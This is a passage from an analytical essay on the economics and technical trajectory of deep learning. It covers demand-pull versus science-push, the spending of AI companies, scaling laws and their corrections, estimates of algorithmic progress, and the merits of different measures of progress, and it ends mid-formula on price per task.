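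Neural networks had at least one market in the 1990s, when banks used a convolutional network from Bell Labs to read cheques. Many researchers still turned to other methods, such as the support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier that dates from 1995. On the demand-pull account, the success of cheque reading should have attracted more of them to neural networks. This is only modest evidence because the market was small, but it suggests that researchers were not following sales.

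Demand did shape graphics processors, but it came largely from people who wanted better-looking video games. A game that redraws a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen 60 times a second has to calculate about 124 million pixel colours every second. The calculations are similar and mostly independent of one another, so designers filled the chips with many simple arithmetic units. These units happened to suit neural networks too.

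Gamers also made the chips affordable. Sara Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million. That is $30 to $80 per chip if a million people buy one, but $30,000 to $80,000 if the only customers are a thousand laboratories buying one each. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its graphics processors for other calculations. The two processors used to train AlexNet were ordinary gaming cards.

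A calculation with invented numbers shows how cheaper chips could change which method won. Suppose a vision program with hand-designed features takes 1 unit of computation and 10 hours of expert work, while a neural network of equal quality takes 100 units and 1 hour. If a unit of computation costs $c$ and an hour of expert work costs $w$, the network is cheaper when

$$100c + w < c + 10w, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \frac{w}{11}.$$

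If demand for games pushes the price of computation below that level, the neural network becomes the better choice, even if no researcher has changed direction and no customer has asked for one. In this sense, demand for games probably helped to select deep learning. People debating push and pull tend to miss this because they look for the influence of a technology's own customers.

### Speech, search and translation, 2009 to 2022

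By 2009, large companies already had products that deep learning could improve. To show that demand led companies to deep learning, we would look for companies that set out to solve a customer's problem, compared several approaches, and developed neural networks because they suited the product best. Evidence that companies instead adopted neural networks after researchers had shown that they worked would support science-push.

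Speech recognition is the strongest case for demand-pull. Microsoft researchers began working with Hinton's group in 2009, three years before AlexNet and before anyone could be sure that deep networks would be profitable. In 2012, groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that deep networks had outperformed the older statistical models on several speech tests, and Google put them into Android's voice search that year. So companies helped develop the method as well as sell it. But they had wanted better speech recognition for decades, and such long-standing demand can't explain why they switched when they did. What had changed was that a university now had a method that looked better than theirs.

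The order was similar in translation. Google launched its translation service in 2006 using statistical methods. Researchers at Google and in Montreal showed in 2014 that neural networks could translate whole sentences, and Google began moving the service to them in 2016. Google started using BERT in its search engine in 2019, a year after publishing it. Advertising also gave companies a reason to invest, because their income depends on predicting what people will click. In 2019, Facebook published the design of a deep network that makes these predictions.

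Companies also hired the academics. In 2013, a few months after AlexNet's success, Google bought a small company that Hinton had formed with his two co-authors, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun. Fanti and colleagues note that Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought DeepMind in 2014 and that Microsoft bought the Canadian start-up Maluuba in 2017. They argue that large firms' technological and economic advantages made such start-ups easy to acquire. In hiring Hinton and LeCun, Google and Facebook were paying for people whose methods had already worked. These hires and purchases moved money and talent into deep learning very quickly, and probably did more than any single product to enlarge the field.

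Demand then began to direct the work, much as it had with machine tools. In 2013, Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as many data centres to run its speech networks on ordinary processors. Google designed its own chip for neural networks instead. The transformer removed another bottleneck, the slow training of recurrent networks. In both cases, engineers kept the neural network and worked on what limited it, as one would expect when demand operates within a paradigm.

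Like Vannuccini and Prytkova, Fanti and colleagues trace modern AI to joint advances in algorithms, data and computing power. The internet supplied much of the data, but people had put their photographs and writing online for other reasons. Deep learning benefited from both this data and graphics processors, which other markets had already paid for.

The growth of language models fits demand-pull less well. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donors' pledges, and it started selling access to its language models only in 2020, after it had trained GPT-3. It therefore went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 before it had much of a market for either. There was some commercial motive, since Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, presumably in the hope of later sales. But hoping to find customers is different from responding to the particular wants of existing ones, which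 is what demand-pull describes.

### ChatGPT and the money for scaling

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". The model behind it already existed, and the company did not know how many people would want to use it. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users.

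If demand now drives deep learning, spending on computation should follow sales, and developers should work on the tasks that customers pay for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the prospectus for its share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in that half-year, or about 55% of revenue. That figure probably includes the cost of answering customers' questions as well as training new models, so the share of revenue that goes into further scaling is probably lower.

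The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but the operating loss was only $693 million. Nearly all of the net loss comes from a non-cash charge, because financial instruments such as convertible notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, though quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%.

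OpenAI's figures are less certain. The $10 billion for its third quarter comes from an unnamed person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections. But Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. A $10 billion quarter fits the lower figure better. OpenAI and Anthropic have also calculated revenue differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

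OpenAI's customers pay for only part of its growth. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. That implies revenue of about $35 billion and spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026, so customers would cover less than half of the spending, and investors or existing cash would have to cover the rest.

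Anthropic depends less on outside money for its current spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic is evidently planning for far larger sales than it has now.

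One could also call this demand-pull, since investors expect customers to pay eventually. Dosi and Nelson recount an old objection that theories of demand-led innovation leave unclear whether they mean observed or expected demand, and how people form their expectations. If expected sales count, almost any private investment in research becomes evidence for demand-pull. Investors also expect those sales partly because earlier models improved as developers made them larger, so demand alone doesn't explain their investment.

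There is better evidence that customers influence what the models can do. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, so the company can see which kinds of work bring in money. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. They use the models for tasks including coding, research and analysis. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over nine months, so a few buyers may have considerable influence. OpenAI, meanwhile, has cut prices and put more effort into AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users.

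These customers choose tasks and prices, and few have any reason to care about the underlying method. A bank that pays for working code would presumably accept it from a system without a neural network if that system wrote better code for the same price.

### Did customers choose deep learning?

Companies adopted deep learning only after researchers were convinced by it, and researchers judged it mainly by its errors on shared tests. The ImageNet contest tested programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, which no one was trying to buy. The tests did reflect some idea of what might be useful, and Dosi and Nelson include beliefs about users' needs in their definition of a paradigm. But in 2012 the choices that mattered most were made by researchers, and demand from the companies' customers mainly expanded the use of an approach those researchers had already begun to choose.

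A defender of demand-pull could reply that scaling might have stalled without the money that came after ChatGPT. This is plausible, because few donors or governments would have paid bills of this size. The further claim that some other approach might then have replaced deep learning is harder to support, since no rival had produced comparable results by 2022. A shortage of money would more likely have left researchers with smaller neural networks.

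Customers may have more power over the choice of paradigm now than they did in 2012. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) found that wind power inventors filed far fewer highly cited patents just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market. One likely reason is that the industry had settled on a standard turbine design, and improving it was more profitable than trying another. Wind power depended on government incentives and AI companies spend heavily on research, so the comparison may not hold. But the AlexNet researchers needed only two gaming cards and a good contest result to get the field's attention. A new approach today also has to compete with products that businesses already use, from companies that can spend billions improving them.

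## How does scaling produce steady improvement?

A company deciding whether to spend ten times as much on its next model can use scaling laws to estimate how much better that model will be. These laws are also the clearest evidence that scaling is normal progress in Dosi and Nelson's sense, because they describe what happens when developers keep the same kind of network, train it in much the same way, and change only the quantities.

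The error these laws predict is called the loss. If a language model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%.

### What ten times the compute buys

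At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of text and in training compute, as long as the other quantities weren't holding it back. For training compute $C$, spent on a model of the best size, they found

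$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times.

The improvement is steady only in proportional terms. Each tenfold increase in compute removes another 11% of the remaining loss, but each increase is ten times as large as the one before. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. An engineer with these results had good reason to increase size first and leave the shape alone.

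Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because text is never completely predictable. Their formula doesn't include this limit, so the loss it predicts keeps falling toward zero.

### A bigger model or more text?

Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how to adjust the network. With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must therefore be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

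Developers seem to have followed this advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 has 178 billion and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion. Three different companies trained these models, all on about 300 billion tokens. This is better evidence of a shared outlook than a smooth curve is. Teams working independently might all arrive at the best design, but 300 billion tokens turned out to be a poor choice for models of this size. The developers probably got the number from the same rule, or from GPT-3 itself.

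Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that it was a poor choice. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because people could have continued any text in several ways. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited training. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$.

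The table applies the formula to Gopher and to Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about the same compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, $E$ | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

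Gopher was already so large that adding parameters could improve it very little, and it was trained on too little text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, even though it raised the typical probability of the right token only from about 13.6% to 14.4%.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, which came to about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters and which developers normally reduce during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. A short run on a schedule meant for a long one ends before the rate has come down, so it scores worse than it should.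 This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

### Correcting the formula

The formula's original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula and got $E=1.82$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $a=0.348$ and $b=0.366$. Hoffmann's team had rounded an exponent too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20, following its other two estimation methods. The corrected constants also imply about 20.

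With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, so Chinchilla's predicted lead shrinks by about half. The correction changes extrapolations far more. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 14 times Chinchilla's compute with the original constants, but more than 6,000 times with the corrected ones, because 1.85 is now just above the floor. The standard error on the floor is 0.03, about as large as the gap between 1.85 and the floor, so we can't reliably estimate the required compute from these data.

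The advice on dividing a training budget is more robust. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't make clear how many parameters each of their models had, and the possible counts differ by up to 15.2%. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 under any of three interpretations. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in the most widely used way of estimating the ratio, which fits a parabola to a curve that is only approximately parabolic. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method recommends about 60% too much text. They estimate that this wastes 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. The waste is small relative to the error because loss changes slowly near the best division.

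This is more than Dosi and Nelson expect of a trajectory, which they say gives no reliable estimate of what the next advance will cost. A developer can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model quite well, but Dosi and Nelson's warning still applies to much longer extrapolations. The floor also makes progress less steady than Kaplan's formula implies. Either set of constants predicts that using ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut total loss by only 3% or 4%.

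### Why a power law?

Researchers disagree about why the curve has this form. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes one common view, that a network learns many separate features or skills of unequal importance. On this view, if their importance follows a power law, so does the loss, and the data determine the exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for data-limited models from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched their experiments, which covered only two text collections.

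Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's networks determine the exponents, regardless of the details of the data. In their account, the part of the loss above the floor falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes $2^6 = 64$ times the compute. This is consistent with Kaplan's much smaller exponent, which applies to the whole loss, including the floor. Better data or a better design would change the coefficients but not the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from three families of models.

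The disagreement matters for how far normal progress can go. A lower coefficient reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a fixed factor, while a larger exponent makes every later increase in compute more effective. If Liu and Gore are right, developers can keep lowering the coefficient, but they would need a more fundamental change to raise the exponent.

### Bottlenecks and what they called forth

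Engineers can use a scaling law to predict what a larger training run should achieve, but they still have to make the run possible. Dosi and Nelson call scaling-up itself "a challenging learning activity". In deep learning, much of this learning has been about bottlenecks, which served as focusing devices, as overheating blades did for makers of machine tools.

Memory was an early constraint. Under Adam, a common training method, the computer stores each parameter, the latest signal for adjusting it, and two running averages of past signals. At four bytes per value, a model the size of GPT-3 needs 2.8 trillion bytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kaplan and colleagues ran short of memory with models above a billion parameters, so they switched to another method, Adafactor. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, Adafactor replaces a million stored averages with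 1,000 row figures and 1,000 column figures.

Another problem is that chips sharing a model must keep exchanging results and can spend much of their time waiting. Engineers split single layers between chips, or gave each chip a few layers and passed the work along like an assembly line. They also processed more text between updates, so that the chips exchanged results less often. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, for their largest models, this stays worthwhile up to batches of one or two million tokens. FlashAttention, a way of organising the attention calculation, saves time and energy by moving less data within each chip while doing the same arithmetic.

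Developers changed how they divide compute between model size and training data to account for the compute used in serving. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher. A developer can reduce serving compute further by training a smaller model than the 20-token rule recommends. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on 3.65 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but each answer would take half as much, so total compute would be lower after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. Developers of small and medium models now typically depart from the rule in this way on purpose, according to Czech and colleagues.

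Sparse expert models also reduce the computation per token. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Google's Switch Transformer had about 1.7 trillion parameters, almost ten times as many as GPT-3. But memory and communication become tighter constraints, because all the experts must be kept in memory and tokens must travel between the chips that hold them. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the benefit seemed to shrink in very large models.

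Developers have also worked to improve data quality, apart from any worry about running out of text, by filtering web pages and choosing the mixture of sources. One team claimed that its filtered dataset made training ten times more efficient, although most older web datasets in the same comparison differed by no more than a factor of three.

The evidence that these bottlenecks directed engineers' effort varies in strength. Kaplan and colleagues say outright that memory limits made them change methods. Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s, so the cost of large models can explain why researchers returned to the idea but not where it came from.

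### Doing more with the same compute

Many of these improvements let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The name may be misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain could come from better data. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions would change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

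Published estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including the 8.4-month figure for language models that Kembery used, but with a slightly wider confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its estimate on the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on how much compute later models needed to match an earlier model's test scores. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the lowest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to rebuild the total from individual innovations. The table converts each estimate into both units.

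| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 2.5-fold | 9 months | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Running open models, from prices | 3-fold | 7.6 months | *The Price of Progress* |
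| Pretraining, rebuilt from innovations | 2.1-fold | 11 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Matching an earlier model's test scores | 60-fold | 2 months | MIRI |

MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. It also measures how fast others can match an existing result, and they may benefit from improvements made after pretraining.

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from an LSTM (the recurrent network commonly used before transformers), they improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have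 given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-p}$ for an old method and $C^{-q}$ for a new one, with $q$ larger than $p$. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new method can match it with $C/f(C)$, where

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-p/q}.$$

The saving is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with $C$ if $q$ is larger. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew in this way, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, but newer and older transformers had almost the same exponent.

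When extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer is 352-fold, and replacing Kaplan's division of the budget with Hoffmann's gives another 3.7-fold gain. Smaller changes bring the total to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At small budgets, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

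The extrapolation is very long, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. They also ran no experiments on data, so the 88% is a share of the gains they reconstructed. Better data may explain some of the remaining gap to 22,000. LSTMs might also scale better with enough tuning.

If the result holds, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas really comes from growth in compute. For example, Gundlach and colleagues find that when sparse expert transformers are trained on ever larger compute budgets, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. This weakens Kembery's argument that efficiency will make strong models widely available, because small developers would have gained much less than the headline figures. It also makes the transformer look less routine than the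 other changes, though researchers still train it in the same basic way.

### Learning curves and Moore's law

Economists knew of similar curves long before deep learning. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This is also a power law, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic scales, and each further 20% fall requires a larger increase in the number built than the last.

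The horizontal axes measure different things, however. After ten doublings, an aircraft maker has built 1,024 aircraft, and the latest takes about 11% of the labour the first did. The maker gained this experience while producing aircraft to sell. After ten doublings of training compute, Kaplan's formula puts the loss at 71% of its starting value, and the model costs 1,024 times as much to train if the price of computation hasn't fallen. Developers have usually trained each new large model largely from scratch, so they pay for most of that compute again when they train the next one.

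Moore's law made computation cheaper, but far too slowly to account for the growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues put its contribution at 32-fold over ten years, or about 41% a year. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If chips improved only at the pace of Moore's law, the remaining factor of about 3.5 a year would have to come from more chips, longer runs and better use of each chip. Chips designed for neural networks have probably improved faster than Moore's law, but by much less than fivefold a year.

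Chipmakers also had to spend more for each advance, because each new generation of factories was more expensive. They could spread the cost over many chips, as an AI company can spread the cost of a model over its users. But under Moore's law, buyers got more transistors on a chip for about the same money, whereas each new best AI model costs more to train. Algorithmic progress is the part of deep learning that most resembles Moore's law, because it makes a given level of performance cheaper. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better algorithms had contributed less to progress than growth in compute had.

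A rough calculation shows how much the trajectory depends on rising budgets. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, their combined growth is about 13.5-fold a year. With a constant budget, hardware and efficiency gains would give about 3.8-fold, half the pace on a logarithmic scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even the 3.8-fold figure is optimistic, because some efficiency gains appear only when developers train on larger budgets.

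## Which measure shows the trajectory?

Training compute, efficiency and loss have all followed fairly regular trends, and people have used each of them to chart progress in deep learning. Dosi gave no rule for choosing among such quantities. In his account, a trajectory runs through several dimensions and progress improves the trade-off between them, so a plot of one quantity over time shows only part of the trajectory. For microelectronics, Dosi and Nelson describe an improving relationship between chip density, computation speed and cost per bit.

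The choice of measure matters most when the variables move in opposite directions. Inference-time scaling, for instance, often makes a model's answers more accurate but also slower and more expensive. A chart of accuracy would show progress, but the developer may only have bought more accuracy at a price that was already available. Progress along a trajectory requires a better trade-off, such as the same accuracy for less money.

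### Choosing a performance variable

The quantity someone plots to show progress is a performance variable. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define performance as how well an artifact achieves its intended function, which rules out many quantities that are merely easy to count. For a theory that is also concerned with changes of design, a good performance variable should meet four criteria:

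1. Users value it, or value something that closely follows it.
2. It doesn't saturate, meaning that it still has room to rise when the technology gets much better.
3. It is comparable across designs, so that one can measure rival products in the same way.
4. It keeps its meaning when the design changes.

A measure can meet one of the last two criteria without meeting the other. For example, an engineer could have measured heat loss in a valve and a transistor in the same units, but heat loss had become a poor guide to which component was better. An aircraft's cruising speed does well on all four criteria. Language models have no obvious equivalent measure, because people use them for so many different things.

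### Training compute and loss

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since about 2020. From 2010 to 2024 it grew about 4.4-fold a year on average, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that takes these figures from Epoch AI. At those rates, training compute doubles every five or six months. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train. Five years of fivefold growth would multiply that by 3,125, to about $10^{27}$.

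Compute has no maximum, and one can count it for any neural network. But it is a poor measure of the trajectory because it is an input. It doesn't measure how well a network performs, and users have no reason to want more of it for its own sake.

Training compute can also fail to reflect progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes large gains on difficult tests during 2025 and reports that they came largely without larger training runs. Someone watching only the size of training runs would have seen little reason for the scores to rise. Training compute is still useful for explaining progress, because one can ask how much each increase improved performance.

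Loss is closer to an output, but it has a floor that no model can get below, and few people want a model for its ability to predict web pages. The average loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits up text. Suppose model A splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, while model B splits it into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. B predicted the passage better, because its total loss is 2,400 against A's 2,600, even though its average is higher. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

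When developers train a model to follow instructions after pretraining, it may become much more useful even as it gets worse at predicting ordinary web text. Loss is therefore a good performance variable for pretraining but a doubtful one for finished products.

### Why single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually from 0 to 100%. Users are more likely to care about the tasks than about loss, and any model that can attempt the tasks can get a score. But the maximum score limits how much improvement a benchmark can show. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose from about 75% to 85%.

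The gain on the exam is twice as large in percentage points. But the share of wrong answers fell by 40% on GPQA Diamond, from 25% to 15%, and by only 21% on the exam, from 95% to 75%. Which test shows faster progress depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones.

Scores also depend on how people run the test. Epoch AI measured an average score of 0.55 for one model over 16 runs. This differed from other published results, and Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why because testers often don't report the prompt or settings they used.

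Sometimes the test itself is faulty. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest group. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the first version of Tier 4. If correct solutions to the flawed problems were always marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60%.

A new benchmark avoids the ceiling for a while, but its scores start a new series. A chart of many short series, each rising from near zero to near 100%, can't show whether progress was faster in the second than in the first.

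### Joining the benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to join these series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, places models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. The method draws on Item Response Theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The oldest models don't need to be tested on the newest benchmarks, because models from the years in between have been tested on some old benchmarks and some new ones.

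As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, or index score. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the benchmark results, without using release dates or training compute. It then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

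The slopes explain why the same rate of improvement in models looks so different from one benchmark to another. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take two and a half years on WeirdML and about 11 months on ARC-AGI.

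The index has no maximum and works across designs, so it does well on the second and third criteria, but it does less well on the first. Buyers don't choose a model for its index score, and Epoch AI itself says that only comparisons between scores are meaningful. The scores also change slightly whenever new results enter the calculation, even for models that nobody has retested.

The scale is meant to be linear, so that a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it, but that equality comes from the statistical model and needn't match anything a user would notice. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could do. If that relation held, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that task length grew exponentially, increasing sevenfold every year.

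A single scale also brings back the problem of treating a trajectory as a single line. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both. The post replaces the index with four separate skills, which is closer to Dosi's multidimensional space.

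The index also leaves out cost, because for each benchmark Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning, whatever that setting costs to run. Developers can also prepare their models for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' parameters do this more aggressively. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its staff helped write it, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

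### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to grasp. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists METR's estimates, though METR doesn't measure every new model.

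METR first has people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The curve has the same S-shape as in the Epoch index, but it uses the logarithm of human time where the index uses a difficulty that Epoch AI has to infer from scores.

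The time people take to complete a task doesn't depend on a model's design, so it remains a meaningful measure when designs change. It has no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit how high it can be measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. METR has since added longer tasks but still calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

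Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows why. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, but the model could complete only tasks of about an hour 80% of the time. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.37. On such a shallow curve, doubling the task length from 14.5 to 29 hours lowers the expected success rate only from 50% to 41%. If METR had ten tasks of around that length, one extra success would raise the measured rate by ten percentage points, about as much as doubling the true horizon would. METR would need many long tasks to tell a doubled horizon from one extra success, and each task requires paying a skilled person for days of work.

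The estimated trend also depends on which tasks and models are included. METR had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. With revised tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those rates amount to about 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year, though they come from nearly the same data. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, estimated about tenfold growth a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

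### Price per token and price per task

Another measure is the price of a fixed capability. It most resembles the measures used in older studies of technology, and buyers certainly care about it. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and thresholds, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. A very steep fall can mean only that an expensive model reached the threshold first and cheaper rivals soon followed.

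But people pay for tokens in order to get something done, and newer models often use many more of them. If a token costs $p$, an attempt takes $n$ tokens and a share $s$ of attempts succeed, the average cost of a completed task is

$$c = \frac{pn}{s},$$

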